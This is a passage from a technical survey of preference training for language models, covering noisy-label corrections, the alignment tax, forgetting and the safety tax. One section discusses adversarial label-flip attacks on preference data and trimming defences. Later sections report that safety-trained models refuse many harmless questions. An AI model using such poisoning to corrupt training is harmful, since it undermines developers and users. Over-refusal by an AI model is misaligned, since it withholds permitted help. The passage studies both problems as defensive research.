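When labels were flipped at random, Geometric Anchor stayed slightly ahead of Dr. DPO, with an accuracy of 59.8% against 58.8% at a flip rate of 40%. When flips were based on length, it did better than both alternatives up to 30% and tied with DPO at 40%. In a test closer to ordinary use, Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped. Geometric Anchor scored 27.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, Dr. DPO 27.4 and SimPO 25.1. On the original labels, Geometric Anchor had scored 35.7 and SimPO 32.1, so flipping labels lowered its score by 7.9 points and SimPO's by 7.0. Geometric Anchor therefore already led SimPO by 3.6 points without flips, and the lead shrank to 2.7 points with them. Each training step takes about twice as long with Geometric Anchor as with SimPO.

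### Reversing suspect labels

A flipped label is still useful if the method can detect it, because reversing it gives a correct one. PLC-DPO, from Cho, Ahn and Yun, softly assigns each pair to three states. A "clean" pair gets the usual loss L(Δ), a "flipped" pair gets L(−Δ), and a "tie" gets log(1 + exp(β|Δ|)), which is lowest when the margin has not changed. To weigh the states, the method takes the pair's βΔ, subtracts its running average over recent batches and divides by its running standard deviation. A strongly positive result favours "clean", a strongly negative one "flipped", and one near zero "tie". Training begins with ordinary DPO, and later corrections apply in proportion to how clearly one state dominates.

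Subtracting the running average can make correctly labelled pairs look flipped. Suppose βΔ has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair at βΔ = 1 has moved in the direction of its label, but it is one standard deviation below average, so it counts as evidence of a flip. Even a clean data set will contain some pairs like this. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of total weight on the "flipped" state was 26.5% with 5% of labels deliberately flipped, and 47.0% with 30% flipped. UltraFeedback has errors of its own, but hardly enough to explain why these shares are so far above the flip rates. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher "flipped" weight than an unflipped pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

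The results are good in spite of this. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on noisy labels and compared its answers with those of the same model trained by DPO on the original labels:

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

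The test set, Vicuna, has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about five points. The gap between PLC-DPO and ROPO at 30% could be chance, but the lead both have over Dr. DPO is too large to be. In broader tests across several models, data sets and benchmarks, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO averaged 60.5%, and its lowest was 41.2%.

Removing the "flipped" state lowered the small model's average win rate over four test sets from 59.0% to 51.6%. Removing the initial DPO phase and the confidence check lowered it to 48.9%, so correcting labels before the policy had learned anything was worse than not correcting them. The "tie" state added only 1.4 points on ordinary data, but it should matter more when many pairs are close in quality. With 30% of the data replaced by pairs of equal quality, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same data 68.5% of the time.

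### Flip rates and anchor strengths for each pair

Close pairs are mislabelled more often than clear ones, so a single flip rate suits neither. Suppose half the pairs have no flips and the other half have 40%. Robust DPO with the average rate of 20% keeps increasing the margin between the two responses without limit on the clean half. On the noisy half, if people truly agree, the margin settles at a change of 6.9 nats from the reference policy at β = 0.1. The proof of unbiasedness applies to each pair separately, so giving each pair its own ε would solve this if the rates were known. RE-PO estimates the probability that each label is right and uses it to weight the observed and reversed directions. Like PLC-DPO, it has to learn those probabilities from the noisy data.

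Other methods vary the anchor strength. β-DPO sets β for each batch and ε-DPO sets it for each pair. He, Zhou and colleagues argue for setting it per pair because some labels deserve more trust than others. Giving doubtful pairs a larger β, however, can also increase their influence on training. The gradient on a pair is proportional to β · σ(−βΔ), and an optimiser cannot cancel β when it differs between pairs. At the first step, this coefficient is therefore twice as large for a pair with β = 0.2 as for a pair with β = 0.1. It becomes smaller only after the margin has grown by 8.8 nats, and it stays larger throughout if the label is wrong and similar pairs pull the margin the other way. A per-pair β intended to protect against wrong labels should therefore come with a separate weight that offsets the factor of β.

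### Deliberate flips

An attacker who can alter labels will choose the pairs that do the most damage, and corrections designed for random flips do not account for this. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study the problem for log-linear policies in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Let v be the difference between the features of a pair's two answers, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the policy. The DPO gradient pushes the parameters along v with strength βw, or in the opposite direction with strength β(1 − w) if the label is flipped. A flip therefore changes the gradient by β times the length of v, whatever the policy. A defender can calculate this amount for every pair before training, without knowing which labels the attacker changed.

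Their first method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the longest v, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest potential impact of any remaining pair, the remaining flips can change the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K). Removing clean pairs adds its own bias. A second version, Soft-Trim-K, gradually reduces the weight of the pairs with the longest v instead of deleting them.

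The experiments flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 comparisons between Reddit replies. When the attacker chose the pairs with the greatest impact, the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the soft version and 0.018 for full trimming. Trimming helped much less against an attack that steered training towards a chosen policy. A quadratic penalty on distance from the reference parameters gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118. At attack rates below 20%, the information lost through trimming could outweigh the protection it gave.

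The main policies in these tests were linear models on fixed sentence features, not language models. In a language model, trimming might backfire because it removes the pairs whose answers differ most. Razin and colleagues restored refusals by keeping such pairs and discarding pairs with similar answers.

### Corrections without a reference

Conservative DPO, robust DPO, Dr. DPO, ROPO and PLC-DPO all keep the reference policy, and Geometric Anchor is the only method here that doesn't use one. The corrections for a known flip rate also work unchanged with a reference-free loss such as SimPO, because they only need the loss on each pair with the label as given and with the label swapped.

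Methods that infer label errors from margins depend on the reference more than is apparent from their formulas. With a reference, every pair starts at Δ = 0, so a low value later means that training has moved the pair against its label. Without one, a low margin may only mean that the SFT model gave the preferred answer a lower probability from the start, which is true of about half of all pairs, most of them correctly labelled. For example, SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1.6 gives a pair whose preferred answer starts 0.5 nats per token behind 12% more weight than a pair whose answers start level. Adding Dr. DPO's multiplier at β′ = 1 reduces this to less than half the weight of the level pair, before training has produced any evidence about the label. PLC-DPO's rule would do more harm, because it would start to reverse many of these labels. A practical compromise is to train with a reference-free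 loss but identify suspect labels by the change in margin since the start, which requires only the stored probabilities of the SFT model.

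## Which earlier abilities survive preference training

Training a model to follow human preferences can make it worse at things it could already do. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, and the part caused by safety training is the safety tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried about this loss because people have an incentive to use an unaligned model if alignment makes models less capable. Anchoring the model to the reference policy has only partly limited the loss, because the KL penalty measures divergence on the training prompts, and most of the abilities at risk involve other prompts.

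### The tax in InstructGPT

The table gives benchmark scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models of the InstructGPT project. Each prompt included a few solved examples. The RLHF models started from an SFT model that had less training than the one in the table.

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
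| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether a passage implies a statement (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Compared with GPT-3, the RLHF model lost 18 points on SQuAD, 13 on translation and 7 on DROP, but gained 10 on RTE.

Some of the apparent loss is in the form of the answers. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and the SFT model only 15.8, but with examples the two were level. DROP marks an answer by its overlap with a short target, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences probably loses marks until examples show it the expected form. The RLHF model stayed behind GPT-3 even with examples, which looks more like a real loss of ability.

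Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by adding ordinary pretraining text to the reinforcement learning updates. Their objective became

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where z is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the new term. Up to a constant, maximising this term is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the pretraining data and the policy, averaged over the data. It therefore penalises the policy directly for giving ordinary text less probability. The usual KL penalty does this only weakly.

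A γ of 27.8 worked well at every model size. Labellers liked the models trained with pretraining text about as much as those trained without it, but training took about twice as long. DROP and translation scores still stayed below GPT-3's, and without solved examples the DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could preserve earlier abilities. The test used a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference, and raised the penalty coefficient β as far as 2, which was 100 times the default. SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Labellers rated the answers highest when β was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly when it was 0 or 2. The KL penalty was useful for controlling the reward, but it did not replace training on text that exercised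 the older abilities.

### Averaging the weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared a wider range of remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data are public. They fine-tuned the model on example conversations and then on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the main experiments, they had the model generate 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

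The remedies included early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added parameters, and penalties on changes to the model's predictions. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. The best tradeoff came from a method that needs no change to training. It averages the weights θ₀ of the model before RLHF with the weights θ after it:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ

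In separate experiments with PPO, averaging also gave a much better tradeoff than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even though the researchers replayed up to four times as much text as there was RLHF data. They suggest that replay did poorly because even this amount was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so many abilities would have had few examples.

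Averaging acts as an anchor in weight space because it undoes part of every change that training made. The effect is exact for a log-linear policy, because averaging its weights also averages its log-probabilities, apart from a constant for each prompt:

π_avg(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1−α) · π(y|x)^α

If training has reached the penalised optimum, π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so the average is proportional to π₀ · exp(αr/β), which is the optimum for an anchor strength of β/α. In the two-answer example from the start of the report, training at β = 0.5 raised the better answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.65. Averaging that policy equally with the reference lowers it to 0.40, the same result as training at β = 1.

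A neural network behaves approximately like this when the two sets of weights are close. Its log-probabilities then change roughly in proportion to the distance the weights move, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance. Moving the weights halfway therefore keeps about half the change in log-probabilities but only about a quarter of the divergence. This holds on every prompt, including translation and reading tasks that never appeared in the RLHF data, whereas a KL penalty acts directly only on the prompts used in training.

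Averaging did better than penalties on weight changes, which also keep a model close to its old weights, so closeness can't be the whole explanation. Lin and colleagues argue that the models before and after RLHF rely on partly different features, any of which may fail on a given input. An average of the two models can draw on both sets, so its features are less likely to all fail at once. Their proof, which covers a simplified one-layer classifier, predicts that averaging helps most where the old and new tasks are similar. They expect this similarity in the early layers of a network, where basic information about words is useful for both tasks.

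An experiment supported this: averaging only the early layers of the 26-layer model improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The researchers then chose separate averaging ratios for the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, though with about 800 prompts this difference could be due to chance. These gains are small, but averaging takes little compute, and a developer can try several ratios without retraining the model.

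### Mathematics scores by loss

Preference training seems to damage mathematical ability more often than any other. Cho, Kim and Kim compared several losses on the GSM8K problems. Their Mistral model scored 41.8 after DPO, 36.6 after SimPO and 29.3 after α-DPO, a variant whose reference mixes the SFT model with the current policy. The corresponding scores for Llama 3 were 55.5, 53.0 and 45.4. Their own method, Geometric Anchor, scored 40.3 with Mistral and 56.0 with Llama 3. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, all these losses scored within about two points of one another.

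Those comparisons don't include scores for the starting models, but the original SimPO experiments do, and the table gives their GSM8K scores. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) uses the DPO loss without its reference terms and adds an imitation term on the preferred answer. The version of SLiC in these experiments also has an imitation term.

| Loss | Reference | Imitation term | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
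|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | yes | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| IPO | yes | no | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| SimPO | no | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| SLiC | no | yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | no | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

Including a reference policy in the loss did not reliably protect mathematical ability. On the Llama 3 instruct model, DPO lowered the mathematics score by 19 points, slightly more than SimPO, which has no reference. IPO caused the largest drop on the Llama 3 base model. The presence of an imitation term was a better predictor of whether the score was preserved. On both Llama models, every loss with such a term kept the score within about four points of the starting model's or improved it. The pattern is weaker for Mistral.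 Two other losses in the same experiments were exceptions on the Mistral base model. The score fell to 4.8 with RRHF, which has an imitation term, and rose to 38.5 with KTO, which doesn't.

The imitation term may protect mathematics partly by limiting what the model learns, since a model that has barely changed will keep most of its old abilities. On the Llama 3 instruct model, CPO and ORPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by less than 3 points, while DPO raised it by 14 and SimPO by 19. A fair comparison of these methods would measure mathematics scores on models whose chat performance had improved by the same amount.

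### Forgetting, format or length

A lower GSM8K score doesn't prove that a model has forgotten mathematics. The Llama 3 base model trained with DPO scored 38.7 in the original SimPO experiments and 55.5 in those of Cho, Kim and Kim. When trained with SimPO, it scored 31.5 and 53.0. Each method's AlpacaEval 2 score is identical in both sets of experiments, so the trained models are probably the same, unless Cho, Kim and Kim copied those scores and trained their own models. If the models are the same, the GSM8K scores differ by 16.8 and 21.5 points because of how the questions were asked and marked.

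This makes it hard to say whether DPO damaged the Llama model. Against the starting score of 46.3, one test shows a loss of 8 points and the other would show a gain of 9, but the second comparison is invalid because nobody measured the starting model in the same way. The evidence for Mistral is firmer because the two sets of tests agree to within 1.5 points on both DPO and SimPO. They suggest that SimPO lowered the score by about 5 points and DPO lowered it by almost nothing.

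The pattern across benchmarks has more than one possible explanation. DPO barely changed the Llama 3 instruct model's score on general knowledge questions, from 67.1 to 66.9. It raised the model's score on science questions from 61.0 to 64.0 and on a test of truthfulness from 51.7 to 59.0. All three tests are multiple choice. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution and end with the right number, so a change in answer style can lower the score even if the reasoning is sound.

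Real damage could look the same, because small errors compound over a written solution. If a problem takes ten steps, a fall in accuracy per step from 96.3% to 93.3% lowers the final score from 68.7% to 49.8%. Preference training could plausibly cause such a fall, because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by only a few tokens, and DPO on very similar answers can make even the preferred one less likely.

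Length is a less convincing explanation. On the Mistral instruct model, CPO's chat answers were about 80% longer than DPO's, but their GSM8K scores were 1.6 points apart. One could separate format from skill by giving the starting and trained models the same solved examples, accepting the right number in any form, and checking a sample of the wrong solutions by hand.

### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning to develop a more general account of forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. They set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure, and used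 no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on earlier abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than SFT. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with sharp losses in other abilities.

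To find out why, the researchers designed an experiment small enough to run to convergence. They trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. The researchers measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing.

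Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers. A quadratic curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's answers instead, and that version of the divergence explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

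The small experiment also gives some evidence that the divergence causes the forgetting. The researchers calculated which perfectly accurate labels required the least divergence, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning had the same tradeoff as reinforcement learning. In both cases, the answers the model learned to give mattered more than the training algorithm.

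On-policy training tends to find low-divergence solutions because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the starting model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a policy with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Its divergence from the starting model, KL(new ‖ starting), is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the lowest of any perfectly accurate policy. SFT on demonstrations that always use the rarer correct answer would also produce perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

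Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the closest perfectly accurate policy, under conditions that real networks don't strictly meet. As β approaches zero, the KL-penalised optimum converges to the same policy. On-policy training can therefore favour nearby solutions without an explicit penalty.

They also tested whether learning from wrong answers explained the advantage. On the science questions, an on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. This suggests that preference training on stored pairs is more likely to cause forgetting than training on the model's own new answers. They did not test DPO, whose reference policy might have changed the result.

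In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also found a more efficient way to get most of the benefit. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused substantial forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it considerably.

A simulation offers an explanation for why SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning, which is unexpected given the mathematics of KL divergence. SFT minimises a divergence that penalises the policy for missing any part of the target, so it should retain old behaviour. It did retain slightly more than reinforcement learning when the policy was a single bell curve that had to cover both an old and a new task. At the same level of success on the new task, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one, compared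 with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the policy had a separate curve for each task, which is closer to a real language model, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while SFT took probability from the old curve and lost 0.12 of the overlap.

### Reasoning training without a KL term

These results help explain why many recipes for training models to reason leave out the KL penalty. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the penalty is not needed to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward model. On-policy sampling already limits how far the policy moves, and training without the penalty does not require running the reference model.

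The penalty can also be too weak to matter. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β at 0.05, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(20), or about 485 million. Even on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a thousand attempts, the optimal policy would be right nearly every time. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO at this β with GRPO without a penalty and found a similar tradeoff between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models learning to follow instructions.

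Removing the penalty changes reasoning scores little. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), GRPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. With the paper's own reward, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 53.3%. These scores show that the model can learn to reason without the penalty, but they don't measure what else it may have lost. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) argues that developers should weigh gains in reasoning against general abilities such as following instructions, perception and safety.

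In July 2026, training methods still differed on whether to use a KL penalty. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, describe the penalty as a feature of common methods, but note that two well-known recipes, DAPO and GSPO, remove it so that the model can learn more. They also dispute the claim that reinforcement learning protects old abilities. They argue that some earlier studies tested models on data sets that were released years before the models and might have been in their pretraining data.

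They therefore trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Both SFT and reinforcement learning caused severe forgetting of earlier tasks. Adding GRPO's KL penalty did not prevent it and made the models learn new tasks less well. The trouble, according to Luo and colleagues, is that GRPO measures the divergence on prompts from the current task. They prove a bound that uses prompts from the old task instead:

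loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √( K/2 )

Here B is the range of possible rewards, and K is the KL divergence between the old and new policies over whole answers, averaged over the old policy's answers to old-task prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a K of 0.02 nats limits the fall in accuracy to 10 percentage points. Once K reaches 2 nats, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer rules out any fall in accuracy.

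*RL's Razor* and *RL Forgets!* are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Divergence on the new task can predict forgetting when a model learns one task and this changes its behaviour on other prompts in a regular way. Luo and colleagues accept this divergence as a proxy when the old and new tasks are similar enough. Their models learned five quite different tasks in a row, so this condition was less likely to hold. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether adding a KL penalty reduces forgetting. The failure of GRPO's penalty also matches the InstructGPT result.

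Old prompts are often unavailable, so Luo and colleagues propose a method that constrains the weights instead. After each task, it marks the weights that changed the most, and during later tasks it penalises further changes to them. This consistently reduced forgetting at three model sizes. No weights are marked during the first task, so nothing specifically protects abilities learned in pretraining at that stage.

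### A safe model as the reference

Developers often fine-tune a model that has already had safety training, for example to improve its mathematics or adapt it to a company's documents. That model can also serve as the reference policy, in which case regularisation towards it has to preserve the results of earlier preference training, including refusals.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured how models changed under such fine-tuning. The further they moved from the safe model in KL divergence, the lower their scores for both safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less. Reinforcement learning can limit this movement with an explicit penalty, while SFT usually relies on small learning rates, early stopping or training only a few added parameters. The paper instead assumes that later fine-tuning will end within a limited KL divergence of the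 safe model, and aims to train that model so that its behaviour holds up throughout that region.

The usual direction of the KL penalty helps here because it heavily penalises behaviour that is rare in the reference, such as complying with harmful requests when the reference is safe. Suppose the reference refuses 99% of harmful requests and fine-tuning lowers this to 50%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence on those requests is 1.61 nats. The opposite direction, averaged over the reference's own answers, would give 0.64 nats.

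The penalty helps preserve refusals only if the prompts used to calculate it include harmful requests. If they make up one prompt in a thousand, the same collapse in refusals adds only 0.0016 nats to the average. On a data set containing only mathematics problems, it adds nothing. A more direct safeguard is to calculate part of the penalty on a separate set of harmful requests. This needs no new labels, because the frozen safe model supplies the target, but it requires extra computation at each update. It would also preserve the safe model's faults, including any tendency to refuse too many harmless requests if the set included such requests.

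Chen, Razin and colleagues ran a limited test of the ordinary KL penalty. Their measure of forgetting included two sets of safety prompts, and their models had already had instruction and safety training. Reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic caused little forgetting on average. Apart from the Llama exception, removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting or to how well the models learned the new task. But the average combines safety with other abilities, so stable scores elsewhere could hide a fall in refusals. Anyone who fine-tunes a safe model should measure refusals separately, before and after training, even when the KL divergence on the training prompts is small.

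## What safety training costs in capability

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its other skills. Estimates of this loss, called the safety tax, range from almost nothing to two thirds of a model's average reasoning score. They vary so widely partly because a benchmark score combines several kinds of loss.

### Three costs in one score

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax through the change in a model's reasoning performance J:

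Δ = J(after safety training) − J(before safety training)

If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop; otherwise it is zero. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar subtraction but uses the pretrained model as the baseline, so its tax also includes the effects of any other training after pretraining.

A score can drop because the model has lost ability and now gets wrong what it used to get right. It can also drop because of over-refusal, when the model declines harmless questions, or because answers have become shorter or vaguer and omit something the question needed. Suppose the model refused nothing before safety training and now refuses a share ρ of the benchmark. If a₀ is its accuracy before and a₁ its accuracy afterwards on the questions it attempts, then

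tax = a₀ − (1 − ρ) · a₁ = (a₀ − a₁) + ρ · a₁

If accuracy is 80% before safety training (a₀) and 78% afterwards on the questions the model answers (a₁), and the model refuses 10% of questions (ρ), its score falls to 70.2%. Of this 9.8-point drop, 2 points come from lower accuracy and 7.8 from refusals. The effect of shorter answers is harder to separate from lost ability, because both lower a₁.

### When refusals count as wrong answers

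Refusals can account for most of the measured loss in capability. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained several chat models on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers) paired with safe responses. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training, on safety data only | Successful jailbreaks (SaladBench) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
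|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| SFT | 0.02 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 66.3 |
| DPO | 4.0 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 67.4 |

MMLU questions have four options, so even a model that had lost all its knowledge could score about 25% by guessing. A score of 9.3% means the model often gave no valid answer. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model often refused harmless instructions. If its accuracy on the questions it attempted had stayed the same, refusing 83% of all questions would explain the whole drop.

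The DPO result is even clearer, because the knowledge score fell by nearly four fifths while the mathematics score did not change. DPO's reference policy did not stop refusals from spreading to harmless questions, which were absent from the training data. The damage can also be broader, as on Mistral 7B, where DPO on the same safety data reduced the mathematics score from 10% to 0.6% and roughly halved the programming score.

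### Huang and colleagues' experiment

The term "safety tax" became common through work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models, each with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All three started from the same ordinary Qwen model and differed in their reasoning training.

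The researchers compared two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every answer begins with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other set was a sample from SafeChain, whose answers contain long and varied reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They fine-tuned all the weights using plain SFT, with no KL penalty, for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

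The table gives the results for s1.1. AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully, as rated by an automatic judge.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
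| s1.1 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal lowered the score by about 0.52 points for each point of harm removed, compared with 0.24 for SafeChain.

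SafeChain's capability loss is less certain than DirectRefusal's. The loss is three of the 30 AIME problems, 14 of about 200 GPQA questions and 21 of the 500 mathematics problems. Few papers report how much chance could affect such differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

On the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported only GPQA for reasoning:

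| Model and training | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distillation | 55.6 | 50.7 |
| – with SafeChain | 54.6 | 42.1 |
| – with DirectRefusal | 40.4 | 6.3 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 29.5 |
| – with SafeChain | 41.4 | 30.5 |
| – with DirectRefusal | 34.9 | 1.2 |

DirectRefusal again improved safety more than SafeChain did, but it also reduced capability more. SafeChain lowered LIMO's reasoning score by 8 points without making the model any safer.

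In one of the paper's examples, safety training made an answer worse without causing a refusal. When asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, s1.1 eventually found one. After SafeChain training, the model reasoned more briefly and replied that there was no direct equivalent. The automatic judge classed both answers as offensive, so the new answer was less accurate and no safer.

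The training sets contained no harmless questions, so over-refusal may account for part of the loss in capability. Huang and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to safety training with reinforcement learning.

### How the cost grows

Mou and colleagues also trained models in three rounds of DPO, adding new types of jailbreak each round. The results show how the loss of capability changes as safety training continues.

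| Rounds of DPO | Qwen 2.5 7B: successful jailbreaks (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: successful jailbreaks (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.5 | 70.4 | 24.6 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 70.2 | 12.1 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 69.8 | 10.9 | 44.7 |

For Llama, the first round cut successful jailbreaks by 10.8 points and lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. The third round cut jailbreaks by only 1.2 points and lowered the MMLU score by 8.2. Qwen became safer over all three rounds with almost no loss of capability. Llama's mathematics and programming scores barely changed even in the third round, so refusals may again explain much of its MMLU loss.

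With SFT, capability can fall much faster. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of examples grew. Ten examples were enough for most of the safety benefit, raising the average share of safe answers on three benchmarks from 38.3% to 89.3%, while 1,000 raised it to 99.5%.

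The exact slope is uncertain, because a second experiment in the same paper also includes a run on 600 unmodified examples, with an accuracy of 29.0%. A limit of 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together may also have distorted some scores. Before any safety training, s1.1 scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%, possibly because s1.1 ran out of tokens on many questions.

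*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, and its reasoning scores stayed stable. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference. They used 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the other two studies of reasoning models. When they raised it, reasoning declined markedly and the model also became less safe. Some of the decline in the earlier experiments may therefore come from too high a learning rate.

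### How often models refuse harmless requests

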